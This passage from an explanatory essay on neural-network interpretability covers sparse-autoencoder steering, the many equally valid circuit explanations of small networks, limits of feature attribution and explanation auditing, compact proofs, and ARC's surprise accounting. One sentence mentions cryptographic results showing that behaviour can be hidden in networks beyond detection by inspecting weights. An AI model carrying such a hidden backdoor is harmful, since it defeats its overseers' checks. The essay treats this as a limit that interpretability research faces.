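| Features, as originally reported for AxBench | 0.191 | 0.140 |
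| Features, when Arad and colleagues repeated the test | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Only features with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 1.075 | 1.072 |

The two- to threefold improvement that Arad and colleagues describe is relative to the original AxBench results. Compared with their own repetition of the test, choosing features by output score raised the average by 86 per cent in layer 20 and 21 per cent in layer 31. The filter also removes concepts whose features have low output scores, so the higher averages cover fewer concepts than LoRA's.

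There is also evidence that a feature's inputs can be a good guide to its effect on the output. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, labelled features with the tags that people attached to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. They measured how well each feature's activity across a post predicted each tag, and kept the best matches. Steering with these features came close to LoRA's performance on AxBench, though prompting was better. Their method also used the output score to filter features, but removing that step made little difference.

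This is consistent with the example of "primary". A feature that is active throughout posts about baseball tracks their subject, which helps the model predict the next word because text about baseball usually stays on that subject. A feature that detects one word helps much less. Arad and colleagues' input score favors features that detect particular tokens, while the tags describe whole posts.

Jørgensen and Hansen used steering results as well as activations. They tuned their method's settings according to how well the chosen features steered the model, although they held out one layer and several websites. They also chose the best steering strength for each feature separately. Their results show that good labels for inputs can identify useful features, but not that every feature with a good label will steer the model as expected. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature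 Selection* (2026) reports that choosing the features whose activations correlate best with a behaviour is not the best way to steer towards it.

### One feature, several effects

Intervening on a feature in one setting may not reveal what it does in others. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) varied both the strength of steering and the number of features they changed. Some features were most active where a model disclaimed things because it was an AI. Steering with these features switched Alibaba's Qwen model to a contemplative voice and Gemma to a collective "we".

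They also found three features that could substitute for each other. Suppressing any one of them left the model's answers on unrelated tasks intact, but suppressing all three at the same strength turned those answers into placeholder text. Someone who tested the features one at a time would have concluded that none was needed.

A unit's effect on the output also depends on the surrounding text. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) removed the same feature from Gemma-2-2B in many contexts and compared the resulting changes in the logits. Removing a feature always subtracts a vector in the same direction from the residual stream, but later layers can turn this into different changes to the output.

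Suppose a feature helps the model copy a word from earlier in the prompt. Removing it might lower the logit for "enlarged" in one prompt and the logit for "find" in another. If no other logits change, the cosine similarity between the two effects is 0, although the feature helped copy a word both times. Someone who saw only the first prompt might say that the feature promotes "enlarged".

Hoang and colleagues report that few features had an effect in one consistent direction. Features linked to facts about cities and countries more often had effects confined to a few directions. Features involved in copying and following rules had mostly diffuse effects but were still important. In one task, the model had to find a label that the prompt had assigned to certain words. On examples the model had originally got right, removing nine features together reduced its accuracy from 100 to 18 per cent.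 Removing nine others with similar activity reduced it only to 94 per cent on average.

### When activations are enough

Someone who wants to use a unit as an alarm doesn't need to know its effect on the output. If a feature is active on nearly all harmful requests and almost no harmless ones, an operator can use it to flag requests for review. The feature would work just as well for this if its outgoing weights were zero, like those of the cat unit's twin. The operator only needs to measure its activations on the kinds of requests people will send.

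An engineer who wants to stop the model from answering those requests needs to know how changing the feature's activation affects the output. Removing the feature shows what the model loses, although other features may compensate. Amplifying it shows what the feature can make the model do, but possibly at activations that never occur naturally. For example, a feature that produces text about cats when amplified to ten times its normal maximum may play little part in how the model usually writes about cats.

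The engineer can estimate how often a given change has the described effect in the same way as they would estimate the accuracy of a single label, and with the same number of inputs. The estimate applies only to that change at that strength, and it doesn't establish why the change works, since several causal explanations may predict the same results.

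## Does complete knowledge of a network single out one explanation?

Each kind of auxiliary information rules out some explanations of a unit. Knowing only the unit's strongest inputs leaves many possible functions, but an investigator who has all the weights and all the possible inputs can calculate every activation exactly. The algorithm, meaning the series of simpler steps that the network's arithmetic carries out, may still be uncertain. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) investigated this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks so small that a computer could list thousands of candidate explanations and check each one.

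### Two ways to look for an algorithm

The main example is a network that computes "exclusive or" (XOR). It has two inputs, A and B, and should output 1 if exactly one of them is 1. Two hidden layers of three neurons each connect the inputs to the output. One way to compute XOR is to check that at least one input is 1, check that they are not both 1, and then combine the results. A full explanation lists steps like these and where in the network each one happens.

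Some researchers start with the location. They look for a circuit that gives the same answers as the whole network when everything outside the circuit is removed. The measure is

circuit error = 1 − (inputs with the same answer) / (inputs tested).

Interpreting the circuit means assigning a logical step, such as "not both", to each neuron. A boundary separates activations that count as 1 from those that count as 0. The interpretation is consistent if the assigned steps always produce the same 1s and 0s as the neurons' activations.

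Other researchers start with a proposed algorithm and look for neurons that behave like its intermediate results. They replace the chosen neurons' activations with those from another input, as Huang and colleagues did with GPT-2 XL, and make the same swap in the algorithm. Interchange accuracy is the share of input pairs for which the network and the algorithm then give the same output.

### How one small network gets thousands of explanations

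Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits with zero error in the XOR network. These circuits had an average of 536 consistent interpretations each, or 45,543 in total. When they started from the algorithm instead, they tried only two candidates, but both fitted, and they found 159 ways to locate them in the network with an interchange accuracy of 1.

A simplified case from their appendix shows how two interpretations can both fit when every activation is known. Suppose a network has two neurons whose activations depend only on how many inputs are 1. The network outputs 1 if the second neuron's activation exceeds the first's by more than 0.2.

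| Number of inputs that are 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First neuron | 1 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Second neuron | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Output | 0 | 1 | 0 |

With a boundary of 0.7 for the first neuron and 0.5 for the second, the first detects "neither" and the second detects "not both". With boundaries of 0.2 and 0.9, the roles are reversed. Either way, the network outputs 1 when "not both" is true and "neither" is false, so both interpretations are consistent on all four possible inputs.

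An intervention can distinguish the two interpretations. If both inputs are 0 but the first neuron is set to 0.4, its activation when one input is 1, the difference is 0.6 and the output is 1. The interpretation in which the first neuron detects "neither" predicts this correctly. The other predicts 0, because 0.4 still counts as "not both" and the second neuron still indicates "neither". Over all 16 pairs of inputs, swapping the first neuron's activation gives an interchange accuracy of 1 for the correct interpretation and 0.375 for the other. The consistency test uses only combinations of activations that ordinary inputs produce, which helps explain why it accepts so many interpretations.

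Some of the counted explanations also barely differ. The appendix lists all 24 interpretations of one circuit in another XOR network, and the first two differ only in how the output neuron would treat a combination of values that never occurs. Four of 56 candidate algorithms could be located in the same network with perfect interchange accuracy. They reduce to two if we ignore which of a neuron's two states counts as 1, and one of those two merely repeats the check that at least one input is 1. The counts therefore exaggerate the disagreement about what this network computes. Where it does so is still ambiguous, because either of two neurons could be performing the "at least one" check.

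### Larger networks and stricter criteria

When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the search that starts with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 for the search that starts with algorithms. These medians exclude networks in which the search found nothing. Fewer than 2 per cent of the trained networks had exactly one algorithm in exactly one place, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit. The circuit counts are lower bounds, because Méloux and colleagues searched only for circuits that left out more than 30 per cent of the network.

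A more demanding task reduced the ambiguity but did not remove it. Méloux and colleagues trained networks with three neurons per hidden layer to compute up to six logical functions at once, expecting the extra functions to make the networks use their neurons more efficiently. The number of explanations fell as the number of functions rose to four, but did not change significantly after that.

Changes to training had mixed effects. Requiring a very low training error slightly reduced the number of algorithms that fitted, but not the number of places where each could be located. Adding noise to the training inputs reduced the average number of perfect circuits from 52 to 29, but raised the average number of interpretations per circuit from 2,270 to 16,400. Networks trained on less balanced data tended to have more circuits, but the size of that effect is doubtful because the fitted line predicts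 a negative number of circuits for perfectly balanced data.

Preferring the simplest explanation still left more than one in these experiments. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) points out that two minimal explanations can be mirror images of each other, in which case no general preference for simplicity can decide between them. Suppose a network has two identical cat units and answers "cat" if either is active. A circuit containing only the first unit and one containing only the second are equally small and free of error. A better-chosen intervention helps here. Removing either unit alone changes nothing, but removing both changes the answer, so the best explanation is that either unit is enough.

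Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s and found 3,209 perfect circuits in its last few layers alone. Adding all the earlier layers to any of these gives a perfect circuit for the full network, so the full network has at least that many. Nobody can list every explanation of a network much larger than this, even with all its weights. Cryptographic results also show that, under standard assumptions, someone can hide behaviour in certain networks so that no feasible inspection of the weights and training data will detect it.

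### What happens if any mapping is allowed?

The interchange test depends on where an algorithm's intermediate results may be stored. If each result must occupy its own neurons, an investigator can swap those neurons' activations. Many researchers instead allow a result to be stored along a direction in activation space. They rotate the layer's activations into new coordinates, swap some of the coordinates and rotate back. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) asked what happens if any reversible transformation, however complicated, can replace the rotation.

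They proved that any algorithm for a task can then be matched perfectly to any network that performs the task, under four further assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts and digital images can.
- Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, there are activations that lead to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to fit the algorithm's steps in the right order.

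The second and third assumptions make so many matches possible. Because every input leaves distinct activations, the transformation can work like a lookup table that identifies the input and supplies whatever intermediate result the algorithm would have computed. After the swap, the reverse transformation can produce activations that make the remaining layers give the algorithm's output. A perfect score is therefore no evidence that the network carries out the algorithm, because the transformation does the computation.

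Sutter and colleagues confirmed experimentally that such transformations can be found. They trained a small network to compare two pairs of vectors and report whether both pairs matched or both differed. With rotations, the interchange accuracy of two plausible algorithms dropped sharply in the third layer, which might suggest that this layer no longer stored the intermediate results. The drop disappeared with flexible non-linear transformations. The most complex transformation gave over 80 per cent accuracy even when the network had random weights.

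Another experiment used Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. The models had to complete sentences that introduce two people and then describe one giving something to the other. The proposed algorithm checks the order of the names and picks the person who isn't the giver. Only the two largest models learned the task, but a non-linear transformation matched the algorithm perfectly to untrained models of every size.

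If the investigator may use only rotations or linear maps, the claim that the network carries out the algorithm, with its intermediate results stored along fixed directions, could again turn out to be false. For the largest model, linear maps came close to a perfect match only after training was complete, and the match roughly tracked the model's own performance. But this restriction assumes that networks store information linearly, and Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that some concepts are stored in other ways. The dilemma in the paper's title is that linear maps miss those concepts, while allowing more complicated maps leaves no agreed point at which to stop.

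Testing on new data is another safeguard. Interchange accuracy was low when the names in the test sentences were absent from the sentences used to fit the transformation. The theorem guarantees that a perfect transformation exists for the full set of inputs, but not that it can be learned from a sample. Sutter and colleagues describe their construction as an extreme form of overfitting and suggest that success on unseen inputs should count for more. But some of their non-linear maps succeeded on unseen examples of the same kind, so an ordinary held-out test is not always enough.

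*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) connects the theorem to an older problem in philosophy. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that almost any object counts as running a program if the rules for matching physical states to computational ones are loose enough. A common reply was that the match must also hold under interventions. Sutter and colleagues' result suggests that this requirement isn't sufficient unless the permitted mappings are restricted too.

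### Are the different circuits really different?

In language models, researchers can test samples of alternative circuits but not list them all. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. They used a task in which the models had to copy a token from earlier in a sequence, with sequences of common tokens, rare tokens or a mixture of the two. The circuits had different connections, but those found with rare tokens generally also worked on common ones, and vice versa. In every model except the smallest, the connections shared by most of the circuits were enough to achieve at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance.

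This suggests that the search procedure had sampled different circuits from an interchangeable set. As a check, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small networks to use two distinct rules, and the same procedure detected the difference. So, at least on this task, different connections are weak evidence of different mechanisms.

*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports that varying seven defensible choices in the analysis produced circuits that did not do the same thing. The circuits found also depend on the level of detail. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports that circuits made of large components are consistent across inputs but similar even for unrelated tasks, while circuits made of single neurons are specific to a task but vary from one input to another.

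In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) studied how three language models answer questions that require two facts, such as a riddle about *The Lion King* whose answer is "Scar". For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and gave them the activations they had on a simpler question (for the riddle, one whose answer is "Simba"). In 28 of 32 cases, the model then preferred the simpler question's answer. Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12 and found that fewer neurons were usually enough. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the preference.

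Such alternatives were more common when the model's confidence in its original answer was low. The search found them in 13 of the 15 less confident cases, but only 4 of the 13 confident ones. Yavuz chose the dividing line after seeing some of the results, so this pattern needs an independent test. The search covered only 12 neurons per question, so it may have missed alternatives involving other neurons.

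### What researchers leave unstated

A causal claim about a network therefore depends on assumptions about which alternatives can be ignored. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, argue that papers should state these identification assumptions, the conditions under which the evidence supports one particular causal conclusion. They list three for activation patching, which replaces a component's activation with one from another input:

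- The proposed circuit includes every path that contributes to the behaviour.
- The replacement doesn't activate a path that is normally dormant.
- The chosen measure of the output captures the behaviour in question.

In probing, a researcher trains a simple model to read a concept from activations, and may then remove the relevant activations to see what changes. Lin and Liu list three assumptions for this too:

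- The concept is stored in a few neurons or a small subspace, not spread across the layer.
- The removal takes away everything the network encodes about the concept.
- The change in behaviour is due to the loss of that concept.

Removing one of the two identical cat units changes nothing, so someone who wrongly assumed that it was the only cat unit would conclude that the network doesn't use information about cats.

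Lin and Liu examined ten well-known papers on circuits, sparse autoencoders, causal abstraction and probing. None had a section on identification assumptions, though six discussed the assumptions in part. The other four did not state them. None of the ten included a test that could have shown an assumption to be false, though three reported some sensitivity analysis. Five treated a good score, such as low circuit error, as support for a causal claim without explaining why the score ruled out other causes, and three more did so in part.

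The evidence that this is widespread is weaker. Lin and Liu picked the ten papers deliberately, and one person judged them. In a larger audit, two people judged 30 papers, but they used only the abstracts and basic details. The main result, that none of the 30 had a dedicated section on assumptions, is unsurprising because abstracts don't contain such sections. The two judges also agreed only weakly on whether a paper had partly disclosed its assumptions.

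Some of Lin and Liu's descriptions are also debatable. They fault Huang and colleagues' audit of GPT-2 XL for assuming that single neurons were the right units to remove, but the audit swapped the activations of whole groups of neurons. This doesn't undermine their basic argument, which depends more on logic than on how many papers fall short. Lin and Liu want authors to say whether a claim is causal, list its assumptions, test or stress at least one, and explain how the conclusion would change if an assumption failed.

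### Does an explanation have to be unique?

One reply to these results is that an explanation only needs to predict behaviour and support successful interventions. Méloux and colleagues take this view seriously, noting that physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which posit different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. Explanations can also differ harmlessly in their level of detail. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) observes that a circuit is always a perfect but useless explanation of itself, so any more abstract account is an alternative to it.

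The reply is convincing when the remaining explanations agree about what the user needs to know. Both interpretations of the two-neuron network correctly predict its output for every possible input, so either works for someone who needs only the outputs. But they give different predictions for what happens when the first neuron is changed, so someone who wants to change it can't use them interchangeably. Méloux and colleagues compared explanations of the same behaviour at the same level of detail, so a difference in level can't account for the ambiguity they found.

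A successful intervention can also give false confidence in an explanation. In a separate experiment, Yavuz chose 12 neurons in a small model that answered questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27 per cent, while doing the same to random neurons had almost no effect. The effect carried over to new questions, so the neurons appeared to hold knowledge about capitals. But replacing their activations with those from a question about a different capital changed almost nothing, because the activations were nearly the same for every question. Describing the neurons as supporting the answer helped predict the effect of removing them, but there was no evidence that they stored which city is the capital.

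*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* offers a compromise between those who want the one true algorithm and those who want only a useful account. Researchers would first specify which questions an explanation must answer, what form it may take and how to measure its errors. If several explanations then do equally well, they should report all of them instead of picking one. Asking fewer questions can't narrow a set of exact explanations to one, because any explanation that answers the longer list correctly also answers the shorter one. Adding questions, especially about new interventions, may narrow the set but can't widen it.

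Agreement among the surviving explanations on the points that matter to a user seems a better goal than uniqueness for its own sake. A doctor who uses the hypothetical X-ray model doesn't need to know which of two identical units detects lung opacity, but does need to rule out that the units respond to hospital markings. Nobody can list all the surviving explanations of a large network to check that they agree, so the investigator has to test the inputs and interventions on which they could differ, or prove a bound on the network's behaviour that holds whichever explanation is right.

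## Can the required information be measured in queries, proof length or bits?

Researchers have used three measures of the work needed to test the inputs on which explanations could differ, or to prove a bound that holds for all of those inputs.

- Queries: the number of times someone must run a function on an input to answer a question about it.
- Proof length: the number of arithmetic operations it takes to check a guarantee about a network.
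- Bits: the number of arbitrary facts in an explanation, plus how improbable the network's behaviour still looks to someone who knows them.

### When an attribution is no better than a guess

Feature attribution divides the credit for a model's output among the features of its input, such as pixels or the entries on a loan form. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if the features' shares add up to the difference between the model's output for this input and its average output for some reference inputs, called the baseline. A method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's share depends only on its own function. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, two of the most widely used methods, have both properties.

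With a single feature, completeness alone determines the attribution. Suppose a lender's model scores applicants on income alone, giving 0.6 for an income of 50,000 and 0.2 for the baseline income of zero. Income then gets an attribution of 0.4, whether the model's score is still rising at 50,000 or peaked at 40,000 and is now falling. A higher income would help the applicant under the first model and hurt under the second.

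Theorem 3.3 generalises this. A user sees the attribution and has to decide which of two behaviours, such as rising or falling, the model shows near the input. Let A be the lowest probability with which the user's rule recognises any rising model, and B the lowest probability with which it recognises any falling one. Whatever the rule,

A + B ≤ 1.

Tossing a coin gives A = B = 0.5, and always answering "rising" gives A = 1 and B = 0. Both methods ignore the attribution, and no rule based on it can guarantee more than they do.

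The theorem requires the baseline to include values of the feature outside the range the user is asking about. It also requires the model class to include functions that behave in either way inside that range and are piecewise linear outside it. Neural networks of moderate size easily satisfy the second condition. Limiting how steep the functions can be doesn't remove the problem.

Affine functions are an exception. For the unit 0.9·x1 + 0.1·(1 − x2), the attributions at (1, 1) with a baseline of (0, 0) are 0.9 and −0.1, the weights that could not be determined from its most and least activating inputs. An attribution gives one number per feature, which is enough for an affine function but not for a nonlinear one.

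These are worst cases, so Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at averages. For the functions a·xⁿ − x, with a drawn from a normal distribution, they found that the attribution at x = 1 has the opposite sign to the slope 25 to 50 per cent of the time. This result needs a condition that the paper's main text omits, such as a baseline with an average of zero. With n = 2 and a single baseline value of 0.9, the signs differ less than 1 per cent of the time.

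The experiments are better evidence of how attribution methods perform in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five tabular and three of images. They used attributions to predict whether raising a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to chance in almost every case. Simpler methods based on the model's slope near the input did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method did much better than chance on images.

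*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows in a related theorem that attribution to single features fails even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features. Attribution to groups of features can succeed for these functions.

### Asking the model directly

A user who can run the model doesn't need an attribution to answer such questions. Suppose the user wants to know whether changing a feature by up to δ can change the output by at least ε, and knows that the output never changes faster than L times the feature. The output needs a distance of ε/L to rise by ε and the same distance to fall back, so any such change takes up a stretch at least 2ε/L wide. A random value from the range hits that stretch with probability 2ε/(Lδ), and the chance that at least one of n values hits it is

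1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ.

With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, each query has a 40 per cent chance of finding the change, so five queries find it 92 per cent of the time. If the output peaks at the very end of the range, half of the stretch lies outside the range. The formula in the main text doesn't allow for this case, in which the user needs 11 queries for at least a 90 per cent chance of finding the change.

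The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that have to change together. For ten features, each query has a 0.4¹⁰ chance of success, or about 1 in 9,500, so a 90 per cent chance of at least one success takes about 22,000 queries. Bilodeau and colleagues give a similar figure, roughly 20,000, for ten pixels of a watermark. For 20 features, the number rises to about 210 million.

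### Checking explanations from outside

In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) consider an auditor who cannot choose the queries and sees only a random sample of a company's decisions, with an explanation for each. Each explanation consists of a region around the input and a simple rule that is supposed to match the model there. For example, a lender might explain a refusal by claiming that it refuses everyone under 30 who earns less than 20,000.

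The auditor can check this only against other applicants in the same region. If the region contains one applicant in a hundred, a sample of 10,000 decisions should include about 100 of them. If it contains one in a million, the sample will probably include none except the person who received the explanation, so the auditor couldn't tell whether the lender had made the rule up.

Let λ be the share of the data in the smallest region that the explanations use. An explanation counts as bad if its rule disagrees with the model on more than a share γ of its region, and the auditor wants to estimate how many explanations are bad. Theorem 4.2 describes a method that works with a number of decisions of the order of

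1/ε₂² + 1/(λ · γ² · ε₁²),

ignoring constants and logarithms, where ε₁ is the permitted relative error in γ and ε₂ the permitted error in the estimate. If every region becomes ten times smaller, the second term becomes ten times larger. Theorem 4.1 shows that this is nearly unavoidable. For any auditing method, there are a model and a set of explanations for which the method fails at least a third of the time unless the sample is almost proportional to 1/λ. This is true even when each region is a simple box and the rule gives the same answer everywhere inside it.

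Regions can be very small when inputs have many dimensions. In one example, the data lie on three concentric spheres, and the model gives one answer on the middle sphere and the other on the inner and outer ones. For any linear rule applied to a ball around a point on the outer sphere, either the rule disagrees with the model on at least a sixth of the data in the ball, or the ball contains at most 3^(1−d) of all the data, where d is the number of dimensions. That limit is about 1 in 20,000 for ten dimensions and 1 in 3.5 billion for 21. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg expect a similar problem with explanations of image classifiers, although they argue this from examples and don't measure the regions.

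### From outputs to units

Both papers concern explanations of a model's outputs, but we can also apply their arguments to a hidden unit, since it too is a function from inputs to numbers. Even if an attribution method gives whiskers a share of 0.4 in the cat unit's activation, clearer whiskers might not raise the activation. Theorem 3.3 applies if the possible units form a rich enough class. It doesn't apply to labels or top-activating examples, which aren't complete and linear attributions.

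A unit treated as either active or inactive is a binary classifier, so the auditing results apply to it as well. If a label such as "cats" is meant to apply to the whole source, its region contains all the data, so λ is 1 and the bound is no obstacle. The 738 inputs needed earlier to estimate one label's accuracy within 0.05 are still enough. Testing a narrower claim, such as "in pictures taken at night, this unit detects eyes", requires many more random inputs. If one picture in 10,000 shows a night scene, it takes about 7.4 million random pictures to get 738 relevant ones.

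An investigator who has the network can do without most of this data by collecting night pictures and running the unit on them. The auditor in the theorem needs so much data partly because it cannot choose which inputs to test, and Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that auditors need more access to the model. But even an investigator with full access must know that night pictures are worth testing.

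### Proofs that use an explanation

A query tests a function on one input, while a proof can cover many inputs at once by using what the investigator knows about the network's structure. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, measured how much this knowledge shortens the proof.

Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers, each from a different random start, to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each transformer had one layer with a single attention head, and their average accuracy was 99.92 per cent. The researchers worked out from the weights that the networks give more attention weight to larger numbers and copy whatever they attend to. Increasing a number by 1 multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4, so a number that is 5 larger than another gets nearly 500 times as much.

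Each proof consists of a program that calculates a lower bound on accuracy from a network's weights, and a mathematical argument that this bound never exceeds the true accuracy, whatever the weights. A mistaken explanation can therefore weaken the guarantee but can't make it false. Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of operations the program performs, because the calculation is much longer than the argument.

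The longest proof tries all 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, inputs. The next one, called cubic, tries only sequences with at most three different numbers. For the input 12, 40, 5, 9, it checks sequences such as 12, 40, 12, 9 and 5, 40, 5, 9, which keep the largest and the last number and use at most one of the others. The attention head averages what it copies, so a mixture of 12 and 5 can't do more harm than the worse of the two alone. If the network is right on all such sequences, it is also right on the original input.

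Shorter proofs also replace parts of the calculation with approximations and assume the worst about the rest. The table shows some of the 102 proof strategies. "Unexplained dimensions" are the numbers someone would still need to describe the network's behaviour fully if the explanation were right. For the longest proof, they are the 64 output scores for each of the 16.8 million inputs.

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
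|---|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% | 1.1 billion |
| Cubic | 34 million | 95.3% | 16,000 |
| Sub-cubic | 2 million | 70.2% | 8,000 |
| Sub-cubic, without correcting for a shared quantity | 2 million | 34.9% | 8,000 |
| Sub-cubic, attention simplified | 4 million | 67.5% | 4,000 |
| Sub-cubic, attention simplified, cruder bound on the error | 4 million | 28.4% | 4,000 |

The cubic proof needs about four million times fewer operations than trying every input, and the accuracy it proves is less than 5 percentage points lower. Using even fewer operations reduces the proven accuracy much more. Proof length is only an approximate measure of understanding, since simplifying the attention halves the unexplained dimensions but doesn't shorten the proof for networks this small.

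The third and fourth rows differ only in how they treat two quantities that depend on the same property of the input. Suppose a network's margin of safety is f + g, where f is 0 or 10 depending on some property y, and g is 10 − f, give or take 1 for other reasons. Adding the worst value of each gives 0 + (−1) = −1, so the proof fails. If we first add f to the average value of g for each y, the total is always 10, and subtracting the remaining variation leaves a margin of at least 9. To use this method well, we need to know which quantities depend mostly on the same property.

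Better explanations also gave better bounds for proofs of the same length. Some proofs assume that attention depends on a single direction, which represents the size of the number. The more closely a network fit this assumption, the higher its guaranteed accuracy tended to be. In the clearest case, the fit accounted for 41 per cent of the variation in guaranteed accuracy between networks.

The guarantee is about the whole network, but the method works for any score with an exact definition. For the cat unit, the score could be 1 if the activation is within 0.1 of c(x) and 0 otherwise. A proof would then give a lower bound on how often "cats" predicts the unit correctly. This requires a formula for c(x), but the presence of a cat in a photograph has no exact definition, unlike the largest of four numbers.

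*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) proposes compact proofs as a general way to grade explanations, because an accurate explanation should give a tight bound and a simple one should give a short proof. It cites two later uses of the method, by Wu and colleagues in 2024 and Jaburi and colleagues in 2025.

### Why small errors ruin the bound

The attention pattern comes from multiplying several matrices, and a rank-one approximation of their product is very accurate. But when Gross and colleagues approximated each matrix separately, which takes less computation, the proven upper bound on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the bound on accuracy became useless.

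A proof has to allow for every way the errors could combine. Suppose 10,000 small errors, each of size 0.01, add up to the final error. If they all have the same sign, the total is 100. If their signs are as random as coin tosses, the total is typically about 1. Unless the proof can show that the errors don't all have the same sign, it has to use 100 as the bound.

Multiplying out the matrices would show whether the errors build up, but the proof was meant to avoid that long calculation. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, understandable reason why errors in a network don't build up. They call such errors "structureless" and suggest replacing worst-case guarantees with estimates of what typically happens.

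### Counting surprise

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that funded the work on compact proofs, has tried to develop such estimates. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* describes a kind of explanation that treats quantities as unrelated until someone points out a connection. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of π's digits are zeros, but that is the natural estimate if we know of no pattern in them. The estimate can change if someone finds a pattern, so it isn't a guarantee. ARC applied this approach to the networks that find the largest number and got estimates much closer to the networks' true accuracy than the proofs' lower bounds were.

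To compare such explanations, ARC adds two quantities:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation.

An event with probability p has a surprise of log₂(1/p) bits, so a fair coin landing heads has a surprise of 1 bit.

Take a circuit of logic gates that computes

(A AND B) OR (NOT A OR NOT B).

The output is TRUE for all four combinations of A and B, because the second half is the opposite of the first. ARC's example has the same design, with eight inputs and seven gates in each half. It outputs TRUE for all 256 input combinations, although the gates look random at first.

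| Explanation | Bits in the explanation | Bits that remain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The halves also have a matching pattern of NOTs | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Every AND in one half is also an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

Without an explanation, each output is equally likely to be TRUE or FALSE, so each TRUE adds 1 bit of surprise. Stating that the last gate is OR rather than AND takes 1 bit. An OR gate with random inputs outputs TRUE three-quarters of the time, which reduces the surprise to about 0.415 bits per output. Describing the pattern of NOTs takes 15 bits, one for each pair of positions. The pattern makes the two halves slightly more likely to disagree, which raises the probability of TRUE to 0.781, so this step saves barely more bits than it uses. The last step takes 7 bits, one per pair of gates, and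 removes all the remaining surprise. Of the four explanations, only the last amounts to a short proof.

A complete explanation doesn't always have the lowest total. For a circuit of this design with m inputs, the same accounting gives 3m − 1 bits for the complete explanation. With two inputs this is 5 bits, while having no explanation takes only 4, one for each output. With four inputs, the complete explanation takes 11 bits, while noticing only the last gate gives a total of 7.6. Each extra input adds 3 bits to the complete explanation but doubles the number of outputs, so with eight inputs the complete explanation has a far lower total than the alternatives.

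The count depends on what we expected beforehand. If everyone already knew that such circuits end in an OR gate, noticing that this one does would add nothing to the count. A reply posted under *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* calls the accounting for many of these arguments "somewhat ambiguous or informal".

Training selects one network from many possible ones, and the size of that selection can also be measured in bits. ARC considers a network fully understood when the explanation's total surprise is no larger than the selection. ARC built the circuit by choosing one half at random and then matching the other half to it, so there was no further structure to find.

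### Three tiny networks

ARC's *AlgZoo*, published in January 2026, applies this standard to networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters. The networks in the best-studied group read a sequence of numbers one at a time and output the position of the second largest. ARC has examined three of these networks closely.

The smallest network has 10 parameters, takes two numbers as input and makes about one error in 13,000. Its decision depends on a piecewise linear function with six regions, so ARC could check each region. Checking the signs of the parameters, and whether four of them were larger than 1 in absolute value, took 14 bits. Comparing two slopes in four of the regions took another 4 bits. In the last two regions the slopes had to match to within about 1 part in 2,048, which required 22 bits. The total is about 40 bits, and ARC thinks this plausibly matches the amount of selection in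 training.

Checking every region doesn't work for larger networks, because the number of regions grows exponentially with depth. For a network that has 32 parameters and takes three numbers as input, ARC reduced the work by using approximate symmetries in the weights, and thinks it more or less understands the result.

The third network has 432 parameters, takes ten numbers as input and is right 95.3 per cent of the time. ARC could explain five of its 16 hidden neurons almost exactly. For example, neuron 2 holds the largest number so far, ignoring the latest number and any negative ones, and neuron 7 holds how far the latest number falls short of the largest. After the sequence 0.5, 2, 1, neuron 2's activation is about 2 and neuron 7's is about 1. These explanations are reliable by the standard used for the cat unit, because they closely predict activations on any sequence.

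The five neurons were not enough to explain the network's accuracy. Most of the other 11 are connected to many others, and the small errors in the approximations matter more as the neurons become more complex. ARC used the idea behind the five neurons to build a network by hand that is right 99 per cent of the time, but couldn't match most of the trained neurons to the handmade ones. This is probably a worrying case for anyone who hopes to understand a network by explaining its units one by one.

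### Competing with random samples

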